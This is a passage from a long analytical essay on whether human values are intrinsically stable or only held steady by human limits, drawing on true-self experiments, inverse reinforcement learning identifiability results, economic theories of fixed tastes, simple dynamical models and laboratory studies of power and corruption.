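Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked which parts of the mind matter most to who someone is. In one study, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that the patient was still Jim. Disagreement averaged 2.3 when the transplant left him unchanged, 3.7 when he lost his memories, 3.7 when he lost all his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his moral conscience.

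In another study, 209 people considered pills that would each permanently remove one trait, and estimated how much the person would change, from 0 to 100%. The average estimate was 60.7% for moral traits, 51.8% for personality traits, 40.4% for desires and preferences and 39.2% for memories. Participants thought that losing a bad trait would also change a person, by 73.6% for psychopathy, compared with 64.3% for losing empathy.

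Strohminger and Nichols also asked 79 people to imagine meeting a friend after forty years apart. Participants judged that the friend's true self would have changed more if he had become racist (74.1%) or cruel (70.6%) than if he had become honest or generous (both 61.0%). Acquiring a taste for classical music would have changed it by only 35.6%. The following year, they studied the families of patients with dementia and related diseases, and again found that changes in moral character, more than memory loss, made relatives feel that the patient had become someone else.

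These findings probably concern a different question from the findings that people see the true self as good. The two seem to conflict because losing psychopathy could hardly change someone so much if it had never been part of him. But people treat moral character, good or bad, as a large part of who someone is, and when they have to say which part of him is deepest, they tend to choose the part they approve of. People also differ in how much weight they give to morality. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of later work, reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits give morality less extra weight, or no extra weight, when judging identity.

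These results support the view that "human values" is a name given afterwards, but they fit poorly with Armstrong's wording. He thought people pick out the *stable* parts of themselves, whereas the participants seem to have picked out the parts they considered morally important or good.

An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues separated what people expect to last from what they consider someone's true nature. They told 280 Americans about people who had changed for the better or the worse. Some participants predicted whether the person would go back to his old ways, and others judged whether his new behaviour was true to his deepest self. All of them then answered questions that measured their misanthropy. The more misanthropic people were, the more they expected a reformed man to relapse. Yet the most misanthropic participants who answered the other question rated improvements 5.92 out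 of 9 for being true to the deepest self, and declines 4.10. So people with a low opinion of humanity tend to regard good behaviour as someone's true nature even though they don't expect it to last. The comparison rests on only 39 people, but it is the most direct evidence here against the idea that people call values "human" because they last.

People may still believe that something good lasts underneath the relapse. Research that De Freitas and colleagues cite found that the more people regard a characteristic as part of the true self, the more they think it can't be changed. This suggests that the labelling premise may have the order backwards. Perhaps people first approve of a trait, then call it part of the true self, and only then suppose that it is permanent. The correlation can't establish that order, but if it is right, the belief that values are stable comes partly from the naming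 and not from any record of what stayed the same.

None of this measures how stable values are. Apart from the relatives of dementia patients, the participants were judging invented people, who had no real values to measure. The relatives were judging whether a patient still seemed to be the same person, not how long values last. A reader's bias in interpreting Hamilton's letter doesn't change what Hamilton cared about. The experiments do affect a common argument for the intrinsic reading, that people's true values have survived every great change in history. If people tend to decide afterwards which values were the true ones, by their present standards, they would believe that the true values had survived whether or not they had.

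### Envy, cravings and unmet ideals

Turner saw no reason to believe the labelling premise, and Armstrong hadn't given him one. Experiments on the true self now give a reason to believe it, but the premise as Armstrong stated it also faces two kinds of counterexample.

Envy is about as durable as anything in human character, but hardly anyone lists it among human values. A defender of the premise could reply that envy was never a candidate, because it is a feeling and not something people care about for its own sake. That reply is weaker for cruelty, because some people enjoy the suffering of others for its own sake, and crowds used to gather for public executions. It is weaker still for addiction. Sotala mentions the addict who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it. He may crave it for thirty years without ever accepting the craving as one of his values, so a desire can last without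 being called a value.

Ideals that people rarely live up to pose the opposite problem. Christians have been told to love their enemies for two thousand years, and few have managed it. If values are the constant part of human conduct, loving one's enemies can't be one of them. But the ideal has lasted, so someone who thinks human values are stable can count the aspiration as the stable part.

A newly acquired value makes a better counterexample. Someone who learns how factory farms treat hens may start to care about the hens that week, and she will call this one of her values long before she knows whether it will last. If she has forgotten about hens by the summer, she may decide it was only a phase. A concern apparently doesn't have to last to be called a value, but people sometimes withdraw the name if it fades, so hindsight may again affect what counts as a value.

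Critics of the premise could also define values without mentioning stability. Sotala proposes that values are concepts that summarize situations in which a person has been rewarded, so that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. He thinks the brain may store these values partly as good or bad feelings attached to the concepts. Such feelings can change quickly. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but when they are short of salt they start to want and like them, and the wanting begins before they have tasted any salt in that state. With a definition like this, researchers could in principle identify someone's values today and later check whether they had lasted.

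Even so, Sotala had to decide what to call a value. He excluded things people want without liking, mainly because such wants seemed closer to unwelcome compulsions than to what truly matters to us. He called this a preliminary conjecture. The choice is sensible, but it lets approval help decide what counts as a value, this time in a definition based on how brains learn.

### Adding approval

The natural repair is to say that "human values" is the name people give to the lasting traits they endorse. That excludes envy, cruelty and unwanted cravings but can still include ideals, as lasting aspirations. This premise is more plausible than the old one, but it needs to specify whose endorsement counts.

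A post on the University of Oxford's practical ethics blog discusses a man named Pierpont, who felt sexual desire for men and disapproved of it, as his church had taught him to. Most philosophers who write about such cases hold that our deepest commitments define us, so Pierpont's real self would be the one that rejects the desire. Members of the public more often say that the desire reveals who he is. In the experiments on the true self, liberals are more likely to choose the desire, and conservatives are more likely to choose the belief that it is wrong. The philosophers are asking what Pierpont endorses, while the public seems to be judging him by its own standards.

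If a trait counts as a value when the people who held it endorsed it at the time, then honour was plainly a value among eighteenth-century gentlemen, and its decline shows that a value failed to last. Researchers can test claims of this kind by recording which of their own traits people endorse now and checking again in thirty years. But this version no longer explains why values would always look stable, because a trait that has faded still counts as having been a value.

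If later generations' endorsement counts instead, the premise does explain why human values look stable, since later people will stop calling a value "human" once they no longer approve of it. But the premise then fits every possible history, so nothing could refute it and it gives us no information about what happened. When a value survives, a defender of the premise can say that people kept the name for what lasted, and when one disappears, that people have withdrawn the name.

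The premise can avoid this problem if its defender treats it as a prediction about how people judge. It predicts that people will disagree about which old values were the true ones, and that their own values will explain the disagreement. Lee and Feldman found that liberals and conservatives gave different ratings, so the prediction has passed one test, though the test used stories about individuals rather than real moral change. The premise also predicts that people will seldom say, "We truly valued that, and we have lost it."

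People often complain that nobody respects the old or keeps their word any more. They are keeping faded values on the list, so the repaired premise can't be true of everyone. It may hold mainly for people who welcome a change, while those who regret it go on naming what was lost.

Communities where honour has faded within living memory would offer a good test. A researcher could ask old people there what honour used to mean to them. If most say that they once cared about the family's name for its own sake and no longer do, the premise fails in that community. If they say that they only ever wanted respect, this could be hindsight or an accurate memory. To tell which, the researcher would need a record of what the same people said while honour still mattered to them.

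## Why choices alone cannot separate the two readings

A record of what people did wouldn't be enough to separate the two readings, because a gentleman who wanted the respect of his peers and one who wanted honour for its own sake fought the same duels. The same problem arises whenever two things that people might value always occur together, and a little algebra shows its extent.

### Different weights, the same choices

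Suppose that before reliable contraception people judged a life by just two things, the amount of sex in it (s) and the number of children (k). To them, a life is worth

a·s + b·k

where the weights a and b measure how much they care about each. Suppose also that nobody can control fertility and that every five units of sex bring one child, so k is always 0.2·s. The worth of a life becomes

a·s + b·(0.2·s) = (a + 0.2·b)·s

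Only the sum a + 0.2·b now affects what anyone chooses. Someone with weights (1, 0) cares only about sex, someone with weights (0, 5) cares only about children, and someone with weights (0.5, 2.5) cares about both. The sum is 1 in each case, so all three value a life with ten units of sex and two children at 10, and a life with fifteen units and three children at 15. They would make the same choice between any two lives open to them. Watching them for longer won't tell them apart, because every life they could lead contains sex and children in the same proportion.

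Two people with odder weights would also behave exactly like the other three. One, with weights (2, −5), dislikes children but puts up with them for the sake of sex. The other, with weights (−1, 10), dislikes sex but puts up with it for the sake of children.

Contraception breaks the link by letting people have fewer children than the formula gives, and adoption or fertility treatment breaks it by letting them have more. The table lists the worth of three lives that this makes possible.

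| Life | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0, 5) | Weights (0.5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 20, k = 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| s = 15, k = 2 | 15 | 10 | 12.5 |
| s = 8, k = 3 | 8 | 15 | 11.5 |

Someone who cares only about sex picks the first life, someone who cares about both sex and children picks the second, and someone who cares only about children picks the third. We can now tell these people apart from a single choice, though we could not do so from a century of their earlier choices.

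Real links are looser than this one. Some couples were infertile, some people adopted and some took vows of celibacy, so a historian has a few cases in which the link between sex and children did not hold. But monks and childless couples may have differed from their neighbours in other ways, so they are an unreliable guide to what everyone else wanted.

### Were the weights there before?

If nearly everyone picks the first life once contraception arrives, that choice shows that their weights are now (1, 0). On the intrinsic reading, the weights were always (1, 0), but the lack of contraception hid this. On the limits reading, they could have been (0.5, 2.5) until the link broke and then changed. Both histories fit every choice people made, before and after. The two readings disagree about the weights people had before the link broke, and the new choices reveal only the weights they have afterward.

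There may also have been no definite weights to find. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, a book on decision theory, consider someone choosing a film from a streaming service. She probably doesn't have a preference between every two films, so she forms new preferences when she ranks them. They count this as a kind of preference change. A farmer's wife in 1700 may likewise never have compared her marriage with the same marriage without children, because she never had the second option. Landowners before the aeroplane were in much the same position, since control of the air had never been separate from control of the land.

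She may still have had a preference, because someone who never faces a choice can be disposed to make it one way, just as sugar that never touches water is still soluble. If she would have given the same answer on different days and to differently worded questions, it is reasonable to say that the weights existed before the link broke. If her answer would have depended on the wording, or on which neighbour she had just talked to, then her weights were settled afterwards by experience, argument and the example of others. Most people were probably somewhere in between. She might have firmly rejected a life with no children but had no view on whether two were better than four.

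Some economists would dismiss the question. Under the theory of revealed preference, preferring one thing to another just means choosing it when both are available, so people who choose alike have the same preferences. By that standard, everyone on the line had identical preferences until contraception arrived. Strohmaier and Messerli reject this view and take preferences to be mental states that cause choices, partly because a preference that merely redescribes a choice can't explain it. If they are right, the farmer's wife and her sister could have had different weights, even though nothing either of them did would have shown it.

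### When people also make mistakes

AI researchers meet the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's aims from its behaviour. They represent those aims by a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every number leaves the agent's ranking of its options unchanged, but the rest is more troublesome. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that, in a fixed environment, behaviour can only narrow the possible reward functions to a family that would all produce that behaviour, however rich the data. Roughly, adding a bonus for reaching a situation and a matching penalty for leaving it does not change what the agent does.

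Observing the agent in varied environments also helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that what researchers infer will carry over to new settings if the observed environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, even when researchers can't identify the reward completely. But such results assume that the agent pursues its rewards competently, apart from some random noise.

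Sotala describes a test in which small children point to one of two trays, one with five treats and the other with two, knowing that they will get the treats from the tray they *didn't* point at. Three-year-olds frequently point at the five and get the two. This behaviour fits equally well with a child who wants fewer treats and knows how to get them, and a child who wants more but can't stop herself from pointing at what she wants.

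Some years before his comment on LessWrong, Armstrong had helped to show how general this difficulty is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divided a person into two parts. Her reward function, R, represents what she wants. Her planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all her skill, biases and confusion. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function fit her if

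p(R) = π

that is, if a person with those aims and that way of pursuing them would do exactly what she does.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. This can be proved in one line by choosing the planner that ignores R and always produces π. So unless we assume something about how people plan, their behaviour doesn't rule out any values.

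The theorem favors the observer by assuming that he knows exactly how the person's environment works and what she would do in every situation, so he can learn nothing more by watching her. Breaking a link between two goods therefore doesn't solve the problem, because he already knows what she would do once the link had broken. The model does simplify people by giving them a fixed set of actions and having them always act the same way in the same situation, but a more erratic person's values would hardly be easier to infer.

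Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference would help, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They found that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fits. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. In another, she only ever wants to do whatever she is about to do. In the third, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option. A program for any of these needs her policy plus a few extra lines. Any other explanation that fits must also generate her policy, so its program can't be much shorter.

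They also proved that every sensible explanation of a person's choices has a counterpart of nearly the same length, in which she wants the opposite and pursues what she doesn't want. For example, a gardener who loves roses and tends them well behaves exactly like one who hates roses and always acts against her own wishes. Because the two explanations are almost equally simple, we can't choose between them by favoring the simpler one.

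The proofs that simplicity doesn't single out the right values require a "reasonable" computer language, one in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number take only short programs. Somebody could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single digit, and no agreed definition of "reasonable" excludes such tricks. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but have not proved, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, so that simplicity favours the wrong values. Their main reason is that the sensible explanation would have to specify the size of every human bias, including why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

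The two readings disagree about the division between wants and planning. Suppose a man drinks heavily until he gains more self-control, and then stops. On the intrinsic reading, he wanted to be sober all along and his planning has improved. On the limits reading, his wants may have changed along with his self-control. His behaviour before and after he stopped fits both readings.

### What ordinary assumptions can do

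Nobody seriously thinks the gardener hates roses. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this point themselves and conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which don't come from observation alone. They hope that a few of these, combined with enough data, would make it possible to infer a person's values. Plausible candidates are that people mostly pursue what they enjoy, that they are bad at judging small probabilities, and that someone who says she is in pain usually is.

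They give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls instead of folding. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. The call fits both aims, though they are opposites. But if we could follow her reasoning and found that she had considered only the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. Evidence about *how* people decide can therefore reveal aims that their choices alone do not, provided that we understand the steps of their reasoning well enough to know what each one means.

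This reply rules out the absurd explanations, but it does less to settle which reading is right, because sensible people give both accounts of the man who stopped drinking. Shared assumptions are also weakest across cultures and periods, where a historian most needs them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. A modern reader and a duellist of 1780 probably have even less in common. The theorem doesn't make past values unknowable, but anyone who claims to know them is relying on a theory of human error and ought to state it.

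### Accounts on which values never changed

Several theories treat values as fixed and explain all changes in behaviour by something else. Economists have taken this approach furthest. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes are stable over time and much the same in everyone, and compared them to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year. They thought that when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in incomes or prices, counting the time and skill it takes to enjoy something as part of its price.

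Music was one of their examples. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that his taste is constant. In their account, he values the appreciation of music, which he produces from listening time and skill, and every hour of listening adds to the skill. Appreciation therefore takes less time to produce than it used to, so he consumes more of it.

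The process runs the other way with heroin. The user values euphoria, but each dose reduces his capacity for it, so the same euphoria takes more heroin. If he is unwilling to give up much euphoria as this happens, he will take more heroin while enjoying it less. This ingenious account explains why addicts' consumption can rise as their pleasure falls, without any change in what they want.

The tastes Stigler and Becker hold fixed are, like the two villages' "fairness", abstract enough to stay the same through almost any change. They admitted that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and defended it as useful. An economist who explains a change by saying that tastes changed has stopped investigating, whereas one who assumes constant tastes has to keep looking for a cause. That is a good reason to assume constant tastes when doing research, but it isn't evidence that tastes are constant.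 Economists can explain anything if they are free to assume as many hidden prices or new tastes as they need.

The claim that people have similar tastes is easier to check. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), an experiment named after Stigler and Becker's paper, Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues randomly changed the opportunities open to some participants and measured attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence. They found considerable differences between people at a single point in time. These traits aren't values in the strict sense, and Stigler and Becker could attribute the differences to skill or circumstances, but the result doesn't support the idea that people have similar underlying tastes.

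In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, the philosopher Richard Bradley (2009) examines the view that fixed and universal tastes can explain behaviour in general, which he calls Becker's thesis. He compares three models of how preferences change. Suppose a man starts carrying an umbrella. He may have heard that rain is coming, which is new information, or he may have heard the same forecast as always but begun to trust forecasters more, which is a change in his background beliefs. The first model allows only changes in information, and the second allows both kinds of change. If he later leaves the umbrella at home because he has come to enjoy getting wet, his basic desires seem to have changed, and only the third and most general model allows for that.

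Becker's thesis can allow for changes in information and background beliefs, but if even one real change requires the general model, fixed tastes don't explain everything. Becker could reply that the man has acquired a skill at enjoying rain. But that reply keeps tastes fixed only by stretching "skill" to include what most people mean by a change of taste.

Strohmaier and Messerli draw a similar line between derived and fundamental preferences. Someone indifferent between two lottery tickets will prefer one of them once she learns it is the winner. Her preference for that ticket is new, but it derives from a preference for winning that she already had. They argue that fundamental preferences sometimes change too, and that learning more about the two careers may not fully explain why a child who wanted to be a firefighter now prefers to be a tax accountant.

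The psychologists Karl Duncker, in 1939, and Solomon Asch, in 1952, made a related argument about moral disagreement. They held that people who seem to judge by different values are often judging different situations. For example, a lender who charges interest profits from hunger when most borrowers are poor people who need bread, but takes a share of the borrowers' gains when most are merchants. A society could condemn interest in the first case and permit it in the second while believing throughout that nobody should profit from another person's desperation.

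This account is stronger than Stigler and Becker's because it makes a definite prediction, that people who come to see the situation in the same way will reach the same verdict. Its weakness is that beliefs can depend on desires. A man who wants to lend at interest has a motive to believe that his borrowers are prosperous. If his desire produces that belief, the change in belief is real but doesn't explain his changed verdict, because both come from what he wants.

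Attention can change even when beliefs don't. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) propose that a person weighs the properties of things in a fixed way, but that only some properties, the "motivationally salient" ones, matter to her at any moment. Someone who has had gallstones, for instance, may start choosing food for its effect on her health and lose interest in whether it tastes rich.

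The main example has four cakes, which may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. The person has a fixed ranking of these combinations, with both properties first, then health alone, then sweetness alone, then neither. Her preferences among the cakes still depend on which properties she is paying attention to.

| What matters to her at the moment | Her ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Both, then healthy only, then sweet only, then neither |
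| Sweetness | The two sweet cakes tie for first |
| Health | The two healthy cakes tie for first |
| Nothing | All four tie |

A woman who thinks only about sweetness prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy, sugar-free one. When she also thinks about health, she reverses her choice, though she has learned nothing new about the cakes and weighs their properties as before. Dietrich and List think economists can't explain all such reversals as responses to information. For example, a man fighting alcoholism may stay out of a bar because he can predict that wine would tempt him once he was inside, though he would know nothing new about wine there.

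Dietrich and List argue that the theory becomes testable once researchers specify which properties can matter, when they matter, or how people weigh them, even though its freedom might make it seem to fit any behaviour. If at most three properties can matter at once, for example, a person can sort options into no more than eight ranks, because three yes-or-no properties have only eight combinations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a similar division in engineering. People demonstrate a task to a robot, then give further demonstrations while attending to features they had neglected. The model assumes that one reward function lies behind both sets of demonstrations and that only attention differs. This assumption is sensible for an afternoon in a laboratory but much harder to justify for two centuries of history.

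Even if a person's weighing of properties is fixed, Dietrich and List point out that her preferences determine it only for combinations of properties she could have compared. If every available life that includes sex also includes children, she never has occasion to compare sex alone with children alone, and two people whose weighings differ only on that comparison will have the same preferences. So a theory built to keep values constant still leaves open how people weighed sex against children before the two could be separated.

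### Four tests for a historical change

These theories suggest four questions about any case in which a society reversed a moral verdict. The table shows what we would expect under each reading, assuming that human limits loosened at about the same time.

| Question | If values stayed the same | If values moved with the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Would people beforehand have agreed with the later verdict, had they known the facts? | Mostly yes | Mostly no, or no settled answer |
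| Do changed factual beliefs account for the changed verdict? | Largely | Partly at most |
| Did separate societies move the same way? | Yes, if they met the same conditions | Yes, if they met the same conditions |
| Does the old verdict on the same case return when the old conditions do? | Not while people keep what they learned | Yes |

Prior endorsement is the agreement that people living before a change would have given to the later verdict if someone had informed them and asked. For the farmer's wife, this means showing her the three new lives and asking her to choose before any of them is possible. Consistent answers would reveal her weights, while inconsistent ones would suggest that she didn't have any yet. Armstrong guessed that a survey about contraception, taken before it was invented, would have produced very mixed responses.

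The result depends heavily on what "informed" means, and it has to mean knowing the relevant facts. If someone must also hear a year of arguments about the role of women before she agrees, the arguments may have changed her values instead of revealing them. Defenders of the intrinsic reading should decide beforehand which errors they will correct. Otherwise they could count every refusal as prejudice that more reflection would have removed, and they would always find prior endorsement. Answers to questions are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them, though it is relatively safe to assume that people usually mean what they say.

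Examining people's factual beliefs tests Duncker and Asch's account more directly. If a society began to permit interest because it learned who the borrowers were, those who learned this first should have changed their minds first, and those who never learned it should have kept objecting. The order matters because a lender who profits from interest may want to believe his borrowers are rich. Beliefs that changed only after the verdict did, or only among people who stood to gain, explain little. Even if changed beliefs fully explained the shift, that would show only that people's values survived that discovery, not that they would survive every increase in human power.

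Convergence between societies is weaker evidence of stable values than people tend to think. Suppose that contraception reaches two countries that have had no contact with each other, and families become smaller in both. People in both countries may always have given little weight to children and only now been able to act on it, or they may have given children a good deal of weight until losing the same limit moved their values to the same new position. Armstrong's comparison with attractors implies that values would converge in this way, since marbles in two bowls of the same new shape settle in the same place. Societies also copy one another, so two apparent cases may not be independent.

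Divergence would be more informative. If two countries with similar values faced the same new conditions and made different choices, this would suggest that their values hadn't settled the matter beforehand and that accident or argument settled it afterwards. Societies that reached the same conclusion under very different conditions would also be worth studying, because the loosening of a shared limit couldn't explain their agreement.

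For the last test, we must distinguish a verdict on a practice from a verdict on a particular case. Many people who accept mortgages and business loans condemn lenders who charge very high rates to the poor. The old hostility to interest returns when borrowers are poor, as they used to be, but we would expect this if the underlying value had never changed. Choices are no better as evidence, because if contraception disappeared, everybody would return to the line k = 0.2·s, where all the different weights produce the same behaviour.

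A researcher would have to ask people about the same fully described case before the conditions changed, while they were different, and after they had returned. If people's verdict changed and then changed back, their values probably depended on the conditions, though Dietrich and List could reply that only people's attention had shifted and then shifted back. If the new verdict remained after the old conditions returned, the simplest version of the limits reading would be hard to defend, because the old value would not have returned with the limit.

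## How human limits could hold values in place

At least five human limits could keep a value constant, in different ways, so a researcher who wants to test whether values change when a limit is loosened has to choose which one to loosen. Armstrong mentioned two, people's limited intelligence and their inability to change themselves at will, but his phrase "pretty limited" could cover several more.

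### Five limits

People have few options. A clerk whom nobody bothers to bribe may stay honest all his life without anyone, himself included, learning how large a bribe he would have refused. New options can also be so strange that people's existing values don't settle what to do with them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines people who serve ants faithfully and try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what people understand. A council concludes that some ants would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light, to watch other colonies develop faster. An ant's preferences about food and predators don't settle whether the council is right. The paper is about how people could instruct a superintelligent AI, and it leaves aside people with enhanced minds. But a woman with options that none of her ancestors could have imagined would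 have the same difficulty applying her own values.

People also can't think very far about what their values imply. A man can love his dog and eat pork for fifty years without comparing the two animals. If he did compare them, he would have to treat pigs better, care less about his dog, or find a difference between them that matters. As long as he doesn't, both attitudes stay the same.

Rough equality of power may support fairness. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined people living among rational creatures too weak ever to resist them. He thought people would owe such creatures gentle treatment, out of humanity, but that justice wouldn't apply to them. If he was right, great inequality of power would threaten fairness more than it would kindness.

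People also die before their values have had long to drift. Suppose a woman's concern for tradition moves up or down at random by a tenth of a standard deviation each year. Random steps partly cancel out, so her typical distance from where she started grows only with the square root of time. That distance is about 0.8 standard deviations after 60 years. After 1,000 years it is 3.2, which is enough to turn an average person into one of the most or least traditional people in her country. This holds only if the steps accumulate. If people return to a baseline, as Vaisey and Kiley's results suggest they mostly do, she might still be close to where she started after a thousand years. At the level of a society, however, some moral changes happen because older people die, so a society whose members never died might keep its values for longer.

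People can't rewrite their own desires. A man who is ashamed of envying his brother can avoid him or take up meditation, but he can't simply delete the envy. He can't delete his love for his brother either, so it lasts through the days when he would gladly be rid of it.

Some of these limits are in a person's circumstances and others are in her mind. More options or more power might only help her get more of what she already cares about, while a longer life or the ability to edit her desires could change what she cares about. The view that human limits only make values look stable is most plausible for limits of the mind, but most of the research is about circumstances.

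### A value and its limits as one system

It is natural to think of a stable value as something stable in itself, like a boulder. But the stability could belong to the value and its limits together, so that neither would produce it alone. A short equation illustrates this:

dv/dt = c·v − v³

Here v is a person's attitude to something. It is positive if she favours it, negative if she opposes it and 0 if she is indifferent. The left-hand side is how fast her attitude is changing, and c is how loose her limits are.

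Her attitude stops changing wherever the right-hand side is 0. When c is −1, that happens only at v = 0. Suppose a persuasive friend pushes her to 0.5. The right-hand side becomes −0.5 − 0.125 = −0.625, so her attitude falls back towards 0. It also returns towards 0 after any other push.

When c is 4, her attitude can still stay at 0, but only if nothing pushes it. A push to 0.1 gives 0.4 − 0.001 = 0.399, which is positive, so her attitude moves further from 0 until it reaches 2, where the two terms are both 8 and cancel. A push to −0.1 sends it to −2. In Armstrong's terms, 0 is no longer an attractor, and 2 and −2 now are.

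Someone who studied her only while c was −1 would see her recover from every disturbance and would reasonably call her attitude stable. More observations at −1 wouldn't show what happens when c is 4. Under the same equation, two people who start out alike can also end up on opposite sides because of a tiny difference in whom they happened to talk to.

However, the new resting points can be close to the old one at 0. For any positive c they lie at √c and −√c, so when c is 0.01 they are only 0.1 away from 0. Armstrong predicted that little of what people now value would remain, but this equation gives that result only if c becomes large. If c rises only a little above zero, the change might be too small for a questionnaire to detect.

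A small disturbance shrinks to about 37% of its size in one unit of time when c is −1, but takes ten units to shrink that much when c is −0.1. If values worked like this and the limits loosened gradually, people would take longer and longer to recover from small shocks before their values shifted. Long-running surveys could in principle detect this slowing as a warning.

A different equation gives the opposite result:

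dv/dt = k·(1 − v)

Suppose k is a positive number that depends on the limits. Her attitude now settles at 1 for any k, so looser limits can change how fast she gets there but not where she ends up. This is the simplest form of the intrinsic reading. When k is 1, small disturbances fade at almost exactly the same rate as in the first equation with c = −1, so an observer who saw only ordinary life couldn't tell which equation was right.

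These equations are only an illustration. Nobody has measured c for any human value, and real values may follow neither equation. The equations show that a value can recover from every ordinary disturbance in the same way whether or not it depends on a limit.

### Power over other people's money

Researchers would have to change the limits to find out which equation is closer to the truth. Nobody has studied people who could rewrite their own desires, or people whose intelligence had risen far beyond the human range. Researchers have studied people who gained some power, money or schooling, or who heard a good argument, but none of these changes loosens the limits Armstrong named. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about his forecast, though they can still show whether values tend to change when people's situations improve by ordinary amounts.

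The best experiments on power give it to people at random, since those who seek power may already differ from everyone else. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with Swiss business students and real money. They used a version of the dictator game, in which one person alone decides how to divide money. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points to make the followers better off, or take 50 extra points and reduce the followers' combined payout by 60.

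The researchers varied leaders' power by giving them either one follower or three, and by giving some of them a fourth option, which earned the leader 150 extra points but took 180 in total from the followers. In the first experiment, 162 leaders each made a single choice. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, repeated the design at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table gives the share of leaders who enriched themselves by making their followers lose more than they themselves gained. The earlier figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the later ones come from simple counts.

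| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Having more options made leaders greedier in both experiments, but having more followers did so only in the first. Even the effect of options is fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues put back 14 leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to keep everyone anonymous.

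The leaders may have been responding to how much each follower lost, which is a simpler explanation than power weakening their concern for others. When a leader with three followers took 50 extra points, each follower lost 20, whereas a single follower would have lost 60. A leader who cared equally in both cases about not hurting anybody badly might take the points from three followers but not from one.

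The fourth option raises a similar doubt. In the later experiment, 25% of the leaders with three options took the extra 50 points. Of those with four options, 29% took the 50 and another 22% took the 150. The share taking extra points was thus 26 percentage points higher with four options, and the new, larger prize accounts for 22 of those points. A leader who minded breaking a norm as much as losing 100 points would refuse 50 and accept 150 without any change in her values.

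Bendahan and colleagues preferred a different account, which they set out as a formula. In slightly different notation, a leader's satisfaction is

L + l·x − θ(p)·max(x − n, 0)

where L is what she starts with, x is how far she goes in favouring herself, l is her gain from each step, and n is the furthest that other people would consider acceptable. The last term is her discomfort at going beyond n, and θ is the discomfort per step. They assumed that θ falls as her power, p, rises. If they are right, power changes how much the norm matters to her. If θ stays the same and breaking the norm has a fixed cost as well, she has only found a prize worth the discomfort.

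Their second experiment made the norm explicit. Before anyone knew who would lead, participants said what a responsible leader should choose, and only 3% picked the option that enriched the leader at the followers' expense. The researchers announced these results, then had 168 leaders make 15 decisions in three stages. All began with one follower and three options, but 72 gained two more followers in the second stage and the fourth option in the third.

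Among leaders who hadn't endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those with low power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with high power. The estimated chance that a high-power leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% at first to 25% after the extra followers were added, then to 39% after the extra option was added. For low-power leaders, it stayed between 13% and 15%.

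These leaders broke a norm they had endorsed shortly before, which is stronger evidence of corruption than a single greedy choice. But norm-breaking again rose most when the prize was larger. More than half of the leaders with low power also broke the norm, so many people were only weakly committed to the standard they professed, even when they had little power. The poll took place before anyone had power, so we can't tell from it whether powerful leaders still believed in the standard when they broke it.

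Giurge and colleagues told leaders how much power they had and then, before the leaders divided the money, asked them to consider three moral dilemmas, including whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. The leaders then ranked the considerations that mattered most to their decision. Leaders with three followers gave principled considerations less weight than leaders with one follower did, by 6.6 percentage points, or about half a standard deviation. The dilemmas had nothing to do with the money, so this difference looks more like a change in moral outlook than the payouts do. But it only covers how people reasoned for a few minutes in a laboratory, and the leaders with three followers didn't behave more selfishly than those with one.

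### Whether power changes people or reveals them

Power doesn't affect everyone alike. In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles and colleagues tested whether its effect depends on a person's moral identity, meaning how central being fair, kind and honest is to their sense of who they are. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful also made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a situation, and people with a weak one less alert to it.

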